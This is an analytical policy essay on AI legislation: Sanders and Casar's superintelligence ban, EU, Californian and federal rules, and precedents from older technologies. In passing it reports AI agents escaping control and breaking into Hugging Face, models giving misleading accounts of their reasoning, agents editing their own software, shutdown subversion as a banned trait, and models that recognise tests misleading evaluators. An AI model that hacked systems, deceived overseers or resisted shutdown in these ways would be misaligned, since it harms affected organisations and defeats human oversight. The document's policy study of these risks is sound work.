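Some sceptics argued that Mythos's abilities must be exaggerated because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched it on several tests, had caused no disaster after its release. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* offers other explanations. Safeguards may be working, most break-ins may still be undetected, or criminals may be slow to change their methods. Mythos may also have been well ahead of its rivals after all, in which case restricting it could be part of why there was no disaster.

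Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare ones. If someone thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, two years without one would lower the probability of the 10% figure only from 50% to 45%, and after ten such years it would still be 28%. These figures hold only if the danger stays constant, but each year's models can do things that the previous year's could not.

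## Bans on development as drafted

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and the models that worried employees in November had no outside customers. A law can cover such systems only by forbidding people to build or possess them. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed such bans. The main difficulty in drafting them is describing the forbidden system so that a developer can recognise it before building it.

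### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill would ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The first covers systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

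The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined in Reason's quotation as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these characteristics, and using it only inside the company counts as deployment. The bill lists six, and Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together describe five of them.

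| Precursor trait | Main danger | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Loss of control | Models did 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Both | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Misuse | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons |
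| Deceiving people | Loss of control | Some unreleased models gave misleading accounts of their reasoning |
| Modifying its own functions | Loss of control | Coding agents can edit the software that runs them |

The sixth may concern shutdown. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists subverting shutdown commands as an ability the ban would cover.

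The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters stays just under the threshold if trained on 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10^24 operations) and crosses it at 17 trillion. The pause would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. For systems below superintelligence and without a forbidden trait, the bill would then replace the pause with an approval process like the one in the proposed MONITOR Act.

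Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

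This design could fail in two ways. First, the end of the pause depends on a president who wants the department to work. A hostile president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by approving weak rules. Second, the ban may not bind the government. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government unless the law indicates otherwise, so a ban on what a "person" may build should expressly name federal agencies. Exempting them would leave the state with the only advanced AI, which is the worst outcome for anyone who mainly fears a coup.

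### How the definitions apply to current models

Whether any current model is a superintelligence under the first definition depends on which people it has to outperform and on which tasks. Suppose testers set 100 mental tasks and a model beats a typical adult on 85, a typical specialist on 55 and the best specialists on 20. It outperforms typical adults and typical specialists on most tasks, but not the best specialists. If the testers added 30 long projects on which the model fails, it would beat the typical specialist on only 55 of 130 tasks, or 42%, and would become legal if typical specialists were the standard.

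The wording announced on 3 September was broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios reported that OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at most mental work. A prosecutor could have used that remark as evidence that Astra was illegal. The remark would be weaker evidence under the introduced version, which requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.

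The second definition depends on what a system could do, regardless of whether it would, so it covers even perfectly obedient AI that an owner could use to seize power. The sponsors, however, mostly talk about machines escaping control. The September summary listed "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment. "Undermining" is a vague word for a criminal law, since a model that helps spies enter one government network arguably undermines the government.

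The ban on precursor traits would affect current models most directly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. A defence lawyer could argue that automating a quarter of the work is not automating "the process". A leading model would be harder to defend on the traits about hacking and weapons. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models.

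Reason therefore has a strong case that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors themselves say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the traits they want to ban. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would spare weak and narrow ones, but the ban on traits has no compute threshold, so a small model with any of the six traits would be as illegal as a large one.

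Under the bill's list of traits, workers could lose the best of today's AI tools as well as future ones, because the ability to write and debug code is useful both to an ordinary software company and to a laboratory building the next model.

Forbidding possession helps address misuse because it covers people who steal a model or download an open-weight one. It would also apply to a university that downloaded an open-weight model for research, unless the department gave it permission or the law exempted it.

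### How they apply to narrow scientific tools

Software that looks for cancer in breast scans would be legal because it does one job, cannot plan and has none of the listed traits. The protein program AlphaFold would probably be legal too, because its developers used well under a thousandth of the computation at which the pause begins.

The ban would be more likely to cover MegaSyn, the drug-design program that listed 40,000 toxins. It ran on an old laptop and has no prospect of becoming superintelligent, but it can plainly help someone design a chemical weapon. If each listed trait is enough by itself, possessing MegaSyn would be a crime. So would possessing many programs that chemists use to avoid toxic molecules, because a user can reverse them to find toxic ones, as the two researchers did. A ban on such tools might be defensible as a measure against chemical weapons, but it would have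 little to do with superintelligence.

A program that only proves theorems, the kind of system Dean Ball worried about, is a harder case. It might find a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in training an AI model. Whether it had the "capacity" to greatly accelerate AI research would then depend on a discovery that nobody could have predicted when the program was built.

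An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, avoids some of these problems by combining conditions. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a guide to the bill, describes superintelligence as a system that can work unsupervised for a long time, is at least as good as people at most kinds of thinking, and might alter itself to escape human control. MegaSyn meets none of these conditions, and a theorem prover fails at least the second. However, the bill sets up a testing programme instead of a ban. According to the text on Congress.wiki, one purpose of the programme is to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence.

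A definition that requires a combination of traits would be too narrow as the only trigger for a ban on misuse. An obedient system that designs weapons is dangerous even if it never modifies itself. S. 5493 covers such a system because any one listed trait is enough, but that rule also covers harmless tools. Limiting the list to general-purpose systems would exclude most of those tools. Legislators could then deal with specialised weapons-design software in a separate law that allows licensed research.

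### The sponsors' reasons and the objections

The sponsors mainly argue that companies are losing control of their products and admit it. At the announcement, they said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also accused all three of racing ahead despite earlier promises to stop if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Casar complained that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

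They also warn of misuse. The announcement says that AI has helped create new viruses and might help someone make a weapon that kills tens of millions of people. Sanders told reporters that he feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. These dangers might justify controls on some existing models, but they are a weaker reason to permanently ban every system that outperforms people.

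Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. Neither appears to gain financially from a ban.

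Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that the country needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also considers the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and too focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

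Marcus wrote on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had published the bill. His point about breadth applies less to the later definition of superintelligence, but it still applies to the list of traits. His objection about acting alone is stronger when the concern is misuse than when it is loss of control. An American ban would not stop criminals from using foreign models, but it would stop or delay the companies closest to superintelligence. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls, but the American ban would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an agreement. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that same week that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", so he is unlikely to seek an agreement on these terms.

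No Congress can bind a later one, so the ban is "permanent" only until another Congress votes to change it. This protects the ban from a president who dislikes it, but the ban would also stay in force if safety research succeeded and Congress was deadlocked. A limit that changes with the evidence, like Koh and Sanguanmoo's, would avoid this problem.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, which would let companies keep developing narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in software, hacking and autonomy. To develop systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would first have to demonstrate "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus argues that this gives companies a high standard to aim for and a reason to fund the research that might meet it.

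That is an advantage over an unconditional ban if the danger is loss of control, but it is risky if the danger is misuse by an owner. A company with perfectly obedient AI could easily demonstrate alignment and control, and the same obedience would help its chief executive take over a government. The oversight condition could prevent this, but only if it means that somebody outside the company can stop the owner as well as the AI.

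Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, not just intentional ones. In American law, people are reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, so anyone who trains a large model knows it might develop a forbidden trait. An engineer could then face prison for an ability nobody intended to create.

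A law that required intent would hardly cover the accident that the sponsors fear, because very few people mean to build a machine that disempowers humanity. A fairer law would protect developers who stop training as soon as tests reveal a prohibited trait, report it and secure the model. Without this protection, developers have a reason to avoid testing for such traits.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. If the present Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one. In November, Casar said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. A narrower bill would avoid the disputes over weapons and deception, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason,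 S. 5493 uses the term only once and does not define it.

Such a definition would have to separate AI help that is already normal from help that is dangerous. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A ban on any acceleration would already cover that work. A ban that applied only once AI did all the research might come too late, because the laboratory would by then have a large workforce of AI systems doing research and little time to react.

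### The British bill and the Statement on Superintelligence

A British bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. In a supporting speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the speaker argued that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The speaker said it might seize control of critical infrastructure and run influence operations, and concluded that a truly sovereign country cannot allow anyone to develop such a threat. ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

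The British argument is about loss of control, so it does not apply to AI that someone controls. A British ban could stop work at Google DeepMind's London offices, but it could not prevent an American or Chinese company from building the same system and connecting it to British networks. Such a law would benefit Britain most if it persuaded larger countries to pass their own.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which prompted the debate between Tegmark and Ball, calls for a ban to be lifted only once there is both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to an earlier Sanders bill, quotes this demand and names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

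The statement is a demand, not a draft law, so it sets no penalty and does not specify who would judge whether the conditions have been met. "Broad" could mean two thirds of researchers or nearly all of them. The statement also leaves open whether researchers employed by the companies would count. Including them would let the companies influence the result by hiring, but excluding them would leave out many of the people who know the systems best.

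Even if scientists agree that a system will reliably obey its owner, the public might still object to who the owner is. A safety test cannot settle that objection, so for obedient AI the second condition, public consent, may matter more than the first. It protects people only if they know who would control the system and a government that wants the system cannot decide alone that the public has consented.

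### What polls say about a ban

Existing polls show broad support for caution but do not establish that people prefer a ban to rules on use. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have supported both, and many people evidently do not see a development ban and a release rule as alternatives.

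In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development, while 73% wanted robust regulation. The 64% includes supporters of both a conditional ban like the institute's and a permanent one like Sanders's, so it does not show how much support each has alone.

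Both sponsors campaign for a ban, and both polls predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the strongest current models. The questions also left out what people would lose under a ban. A more useful poll would ask people to choose between a ban and strict rules on use, telling half of them that the ban might delay medical treatments and the other half that the rules might fail to stop a terrorist. If support differed greatly between the two halves, legislators should be wary of claiming a mandate for either policy.

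### Defining a system before anyone builds it

Criminal law often uses vague terms. Courts can decide after a death whether it was murder or manslaughter, and society survives an occasional mistake. With superintelligence, mistakenly allowing a project could be catastrophic, while reading the law too broadly could imprison somebody for building a useful program. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A law that uses a phrase such as "could lead to" superintelligence and carries a 20-year prison sentence would be open to that challenge.

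A ban defined by an outcome, such as the disempowerment of humanity, is easy to understand, but the outcome can be proved only after it has happened, when it is too late for a trial. The second definition in S. 5493 is meant to avoid this by banning the ability to cause the outcome. A court would then have to decide whether a system could defeat every government and army that might resist it, which nobody can test safely.

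If a ban is defined by narrower abilities, testers can measure them, for example by checking whether a model can complete a research project or break into a practice network. But a model must be trained before it can be tested, and by then the developer may already have broken the law. Developers can reduce this risk by testing at intervals during training and stopping early. If the legal limit is a score of 80 and a test can understate a model's ability by 10 points, a developer who stops at a measured score of 80 may unknowingly have trained a model at 90. To be sure of staying within the limit, the developer would have to stop at 70, giving up some legal capability if the test was accurate.

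The result also depends on who does the testing. OpenAI's framework sets out what the company must do if a model reaches the critical level of hacking ability. Bilge cites a Financial Times report that the company dismantled the team responsible for judging whether a model had reached that level, within days of saying that it could no longer rule it out. A law that relies on developers to test their own models would be vulnerable to such reorganisations. Government testers would be more independent, though a model that recognises a test could mislead them as well.

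A limit on training compute is the clearest kind for a developer to follow, but it goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and the pause would no longer cover it. The limit would still cover obsolete models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Outside estimates put its training compute at about twice the bill's threshold.

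A limit defined by comparison with a named model also becomes outdated as models improve. The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That request was clear and demanding when GPT-4 was the best model available, but as a permanent law it would now forbid many ordinary systems.

Sanders had earlier tried to restrict data centres instead of models. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which he introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Inspectors can easily see a building site, and anyone can verify the vote that would end the moratorium. But the bill would let existing data centres keep training more dangerous models, and it would block new data centres even if they were meant for harmless services.

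S. 5493 sensibly combines a compute threshold with tests of ability, since each can catch systems that the other misses. Its weakness is that meeting any one of these criteria can bring the law's full penalties. A better draft would use compute to decide which models need testing, and would reserve prison for people who keep building after a test reveals a dangerous ability or who evade the test. The department could lower the compute threshold as methods improve, within limits set by Congress. Technical studies of enforcement need to establish whether inspectors could detect training runs above such a threshold.

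## Rules on use and release in law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply from the start of a training run. Enacted AI laws mostly apply later. They attach duties to a particular use, a large model, its developer or its release, and may not cover dangers that arise elsewhere.

### Forbidden and high-risk uses in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, forbids some uses outright. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a facial-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet. These prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

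An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December. Like a ban on DeepNude, it prevents almost no legitimate use. It will be hard to enforce, because people can run open-weight image generators on their own computers. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of whether it works. There is also little evidence on compliance with the older prohibitions, partly because a company can drop a forbidden product without announcing it.

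The Act allows other uses under certain conditions. Companies that supply AI for high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, will have to manage its risks, keep logs and let people oversee it. The amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody has had to comply yet, so the only figures on cost are forecasts. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance and verification would together add €9,000 to €14,500 to the cost of a typical €170,000 system, or 5% to 9%. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

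Rules on use can also burden developers indirectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules are often more burdensome than rules on models, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI.

These rules do little about catastrophic misuse. Designing a chemical weapon is on neither of the Act's lists, and criminal law already forbids it. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't restrain a government that wants obedient AI for those purposes.

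### Large models in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to catastrophe. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties cover misuse and loss of control, and they also apply to open-weight models.

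The threshold is the same as in the Sanders bill, but crossing it in Europe brings duties instead of a halt. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so there has been too little enforcement to judge.

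The EU AI Act can't stop development because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company that never offers its model in Europe also largely avoids the rules.

Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Suppose a developer needs 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model, but the first attempt fails halfway and the developer has to start again. The model is below the European threshold if only the successful run counts, but the two runs together total 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several such problems. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and a model that keeps learning after release has no obvious end to its training. A regulator can settle each case, but it would have to keep revising its answers.

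### Laws that cover the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead decide which companies to regulate, and apply the rules to each company as a whole. A law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. In 2025, they thought this would include five to ten American firms. Lawmakers already regulate banks and insurers as companies because their products change too quickly for a law to list. Such rules can also cover things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how a company protects secret algorithms or whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

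This approach can cover misuse by a company's own leaders, but it is weaker against misuse by outsiders. A thief who copies a model's weights spends almost nothing on research, and so stays under the spending limit. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, so companies below the limit will eventually be able to train what only the largest can train now. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other laws would still have to deal with narrow systems and ordinary crimes.

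California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, describe the risks of each new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

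Unlike most release rules, these laws also cover internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a federal draft and finds that both require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from a developer's own use of its models. But reporting a risk doesn't prevent a developer from using a model, and SB 53 gives no official the power to block one. New York's legislature first passed a version that forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that rule.

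SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The law didn't make OpenAI act on those warnings, though it may have improved safety elsewhere. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds in September. Publishing a framework and a few reports probably also costs such a company very little, though reliable figures are lacking.

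*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, points out that California's remaining choices about how to implement the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. One important choice is how closely officials check what companies tell them.

### Release: a voluntary review with export controls behind it

The federal government has used much stronger powers with much less law behind them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security noted that the order invoked no statute that would allow one, and predicted that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one without such authority.

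Ten days later, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone until 1 July, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

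RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reported that OpenAI agreed under pressure to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said that this should not become "the long-term default". In July, CNBC reported that officials were now deciding who got access to new models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases.

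The administration finished its framework for these reviews in early August but didn't publish it. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the administration asks for testing only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American open-weight models. To prevent misuse, open-weight models need review more than closed ones, because nobody can withdraw them after release. The exemption does less harm while they remain several months behind closed models.

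Taking part is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. That fear seems reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and lists basic matters that remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked the president in September to publish the framework.

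Secrecy matters more here than in most licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal had less to do with danger than with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. This is only a suspicion, and Amazon's researchers did find a way around a safeguard. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a punishment. Officials who want obedient AI for surveillance could use the same discretion against a company that refuses to supply it.

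Companies did what the government asked, so these rules have a better compliance record than the others. Whether this prevented any harm is unknown. The main documented drawbacks are delays. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, and OpenAI postponed its next tools while officials completed the framework. RANE warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, but delays of a few weeks are weak evidence for that.

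A fixed 30-day review would be fairly cheap. Development continues during the review, so the public would stay one month behind. In the earlier example, where better AI raises annual growth from 2% to 3%, a one-month lag costs about 0.08% of output, or roughly $80 billion a year for the world economy, compared with 4.8% of output for a five-year ban on development. A review with no deadline could cost far more and would be harder for companies to plan for.

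### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outsider to assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

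Unlike the release framework, the accord covers training and internal use. It deals with both loss of control and misuse by customers. An independent board committee could also restrain a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI, but in some technology companies the chief executive controls most of the votes that elect the board.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord has at least led to a deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Whether they do will be the first real evidence of compliance. The audits' value will depend on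 what the auditors may see and publish, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over both.

### Three bills before Congress

Three serious proposals now before Congress would replace these informal arrangements with law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

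The FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, since revised, resembled the state laws but had stronger penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, that version also based coverage on a developer's spending on AI research and development, partly to spare smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this kind of trigger.

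Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would write the present practice into law. Training would remain legal, although companies might invest less in models that they could be forbidden to sell. That deterrent weakens as companies benefit more from using models internally, for instance to do their own research.

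The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. The center could require a set level of human oversight as well, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

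| Rule | Status | Could it stop development? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | No, but the Commission can have a large model withdrawn from sale |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| US release framework | Voluntary and unpublished | No, but the government can delay or restrict release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Only if a company decides to stop |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Not generally, but the government could block a dangerous model |
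| MONITOR Act | Pending | No, but it could keep a model off the market |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, by limiting the growth of capabilities or the resources used |

The SAFE AI Act's limit on growth is close to the adjustable speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Officials could set it at zero and later relax it without a new law. But the same officials could be too lenient or set limits to suit a favoured company.

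Most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, which implies that they could catch up with today's leading models in less than half that time. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as targeted powers for a "serious and immediate danger".

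### A customer who designs a weapon

Suppose a chemist pays for access to a frontier model that its developer released lawfully and runs on its own servers. Over six weeks, the chemist uses it to help design a chemical weapon, breaking the work into questions that look like ordinary research. The model follows instructions throughout, so nobody has lost control of it.

The chemist is guilty of a serious crime in the United States and Europe, with or without AI. Anderljung and colleagues observed in January 2024 that many harmful uses of AI were already illegal, so a new law on use would add little.

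The developer's position is much less certain. If nobody has been hurt, there is no victim to sue it. If the chemist carries out an attack, American victims could sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonably weak and that it should have foreseen such a crime. Transparency laws may help them, because a company that has published an assessment that its model can help people make known chemical weapons would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. Even so, Anderljung and colleagues thought that holding companies liable for reckless releases would probably require new legislation.

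SB 53 wouldn't compensate the victims. California could fine a developer that broke its own safety framework, but the money would go to the state. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it fits the chemist's case poorly because the model did what the chemist intended and the chemist carried out the attack. Unless the final text says otherwise, the strictest liability rule in the three bills may not cover misuse of a model that does what its user intends.

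European victims may have an easier claim. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, doesn't require them to prove that the developer was careless. They would still have to prove that the model was defective, which means arguing that a product can be defective because it followed its customer's instructions.

No current rule would have stopped the developer from training the model. Before release, the model might have gone through the federal review, but only because of its hacking skills, since chemistry skills don't trigger a review under the framework. European law requires the developer of a model this large to assess and reduce such risks. Testers could have found that the model helps chemists too much, and the developer could have blocked the subject or limited it to vetted professionals, though the chemist might well have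 passed the vetting.

The best opportunity was probably during the six weeks of use, when the developer could see every question. With good monitoring, it might have noticed what the questions had in common. It could then have closed the account and called the police. A chemical supplier might also have refused a suspicious order.

SB 53 would not necessarily have required that call. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on harm that has already happened, so a finished design that had not yet hurt anyone would probably not count. Amending the law to require prompt reports of credible attempts to make weapons would be a modest change. It would have little effect on honest users, provided that developers reported only strong evidence and not every chemist who asked about toxins.

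If the chemist had downloaded an open-weight model instead, no company would have seen the questions. Anderljung and colleagues cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Whoever decided to publish the weights would have been the last person able to prevent the design, and the American framework exempts that decision from review.

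## How earlier dangerous technologies were banned or regulated

Most AI laws are too new to show whether banning development works better than regulating use. Governments have tried both with older technologies, in some cases for decades.

| Technology | What the rule forbade | How violations could come to light | Benefit given up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Developing, making or keeping them | Intelligence and defectors, but no inspections | A weapon; peaceful biology continued | The Soviet Union built a huge secret programme |
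| Human reproductive cloning, from the late 1990s | Creating a cloned child | A genetic test of the child, or publicity | A possible fertility treatment | No confirmed birth |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Publications and colleagues | About seven months of some research | Scientists paused, then worked under safety rules |
| Civil nuclear power in the United States, from 1946 | Building or running a reactor without official permission | Reactors are large and need special fuel | Some low-carbon electricity | New construction nearly stopped for decades |
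| British machinery and skills, 1695–1843 | Exporting machines and recruiting skilled workers for jobs abroad | Customs searches and informers | Foreign sales and higher wages | Both leaked abroad, and Parliament gave up |

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for banning AI development to prevent misuse. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament office. It took effect in 1975 and now has 189 member states, which may keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. This exception preserved nearly all the economic value of biology, but it also let violators pass off weapons work as peaceful.

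The treaty does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto on the Council.

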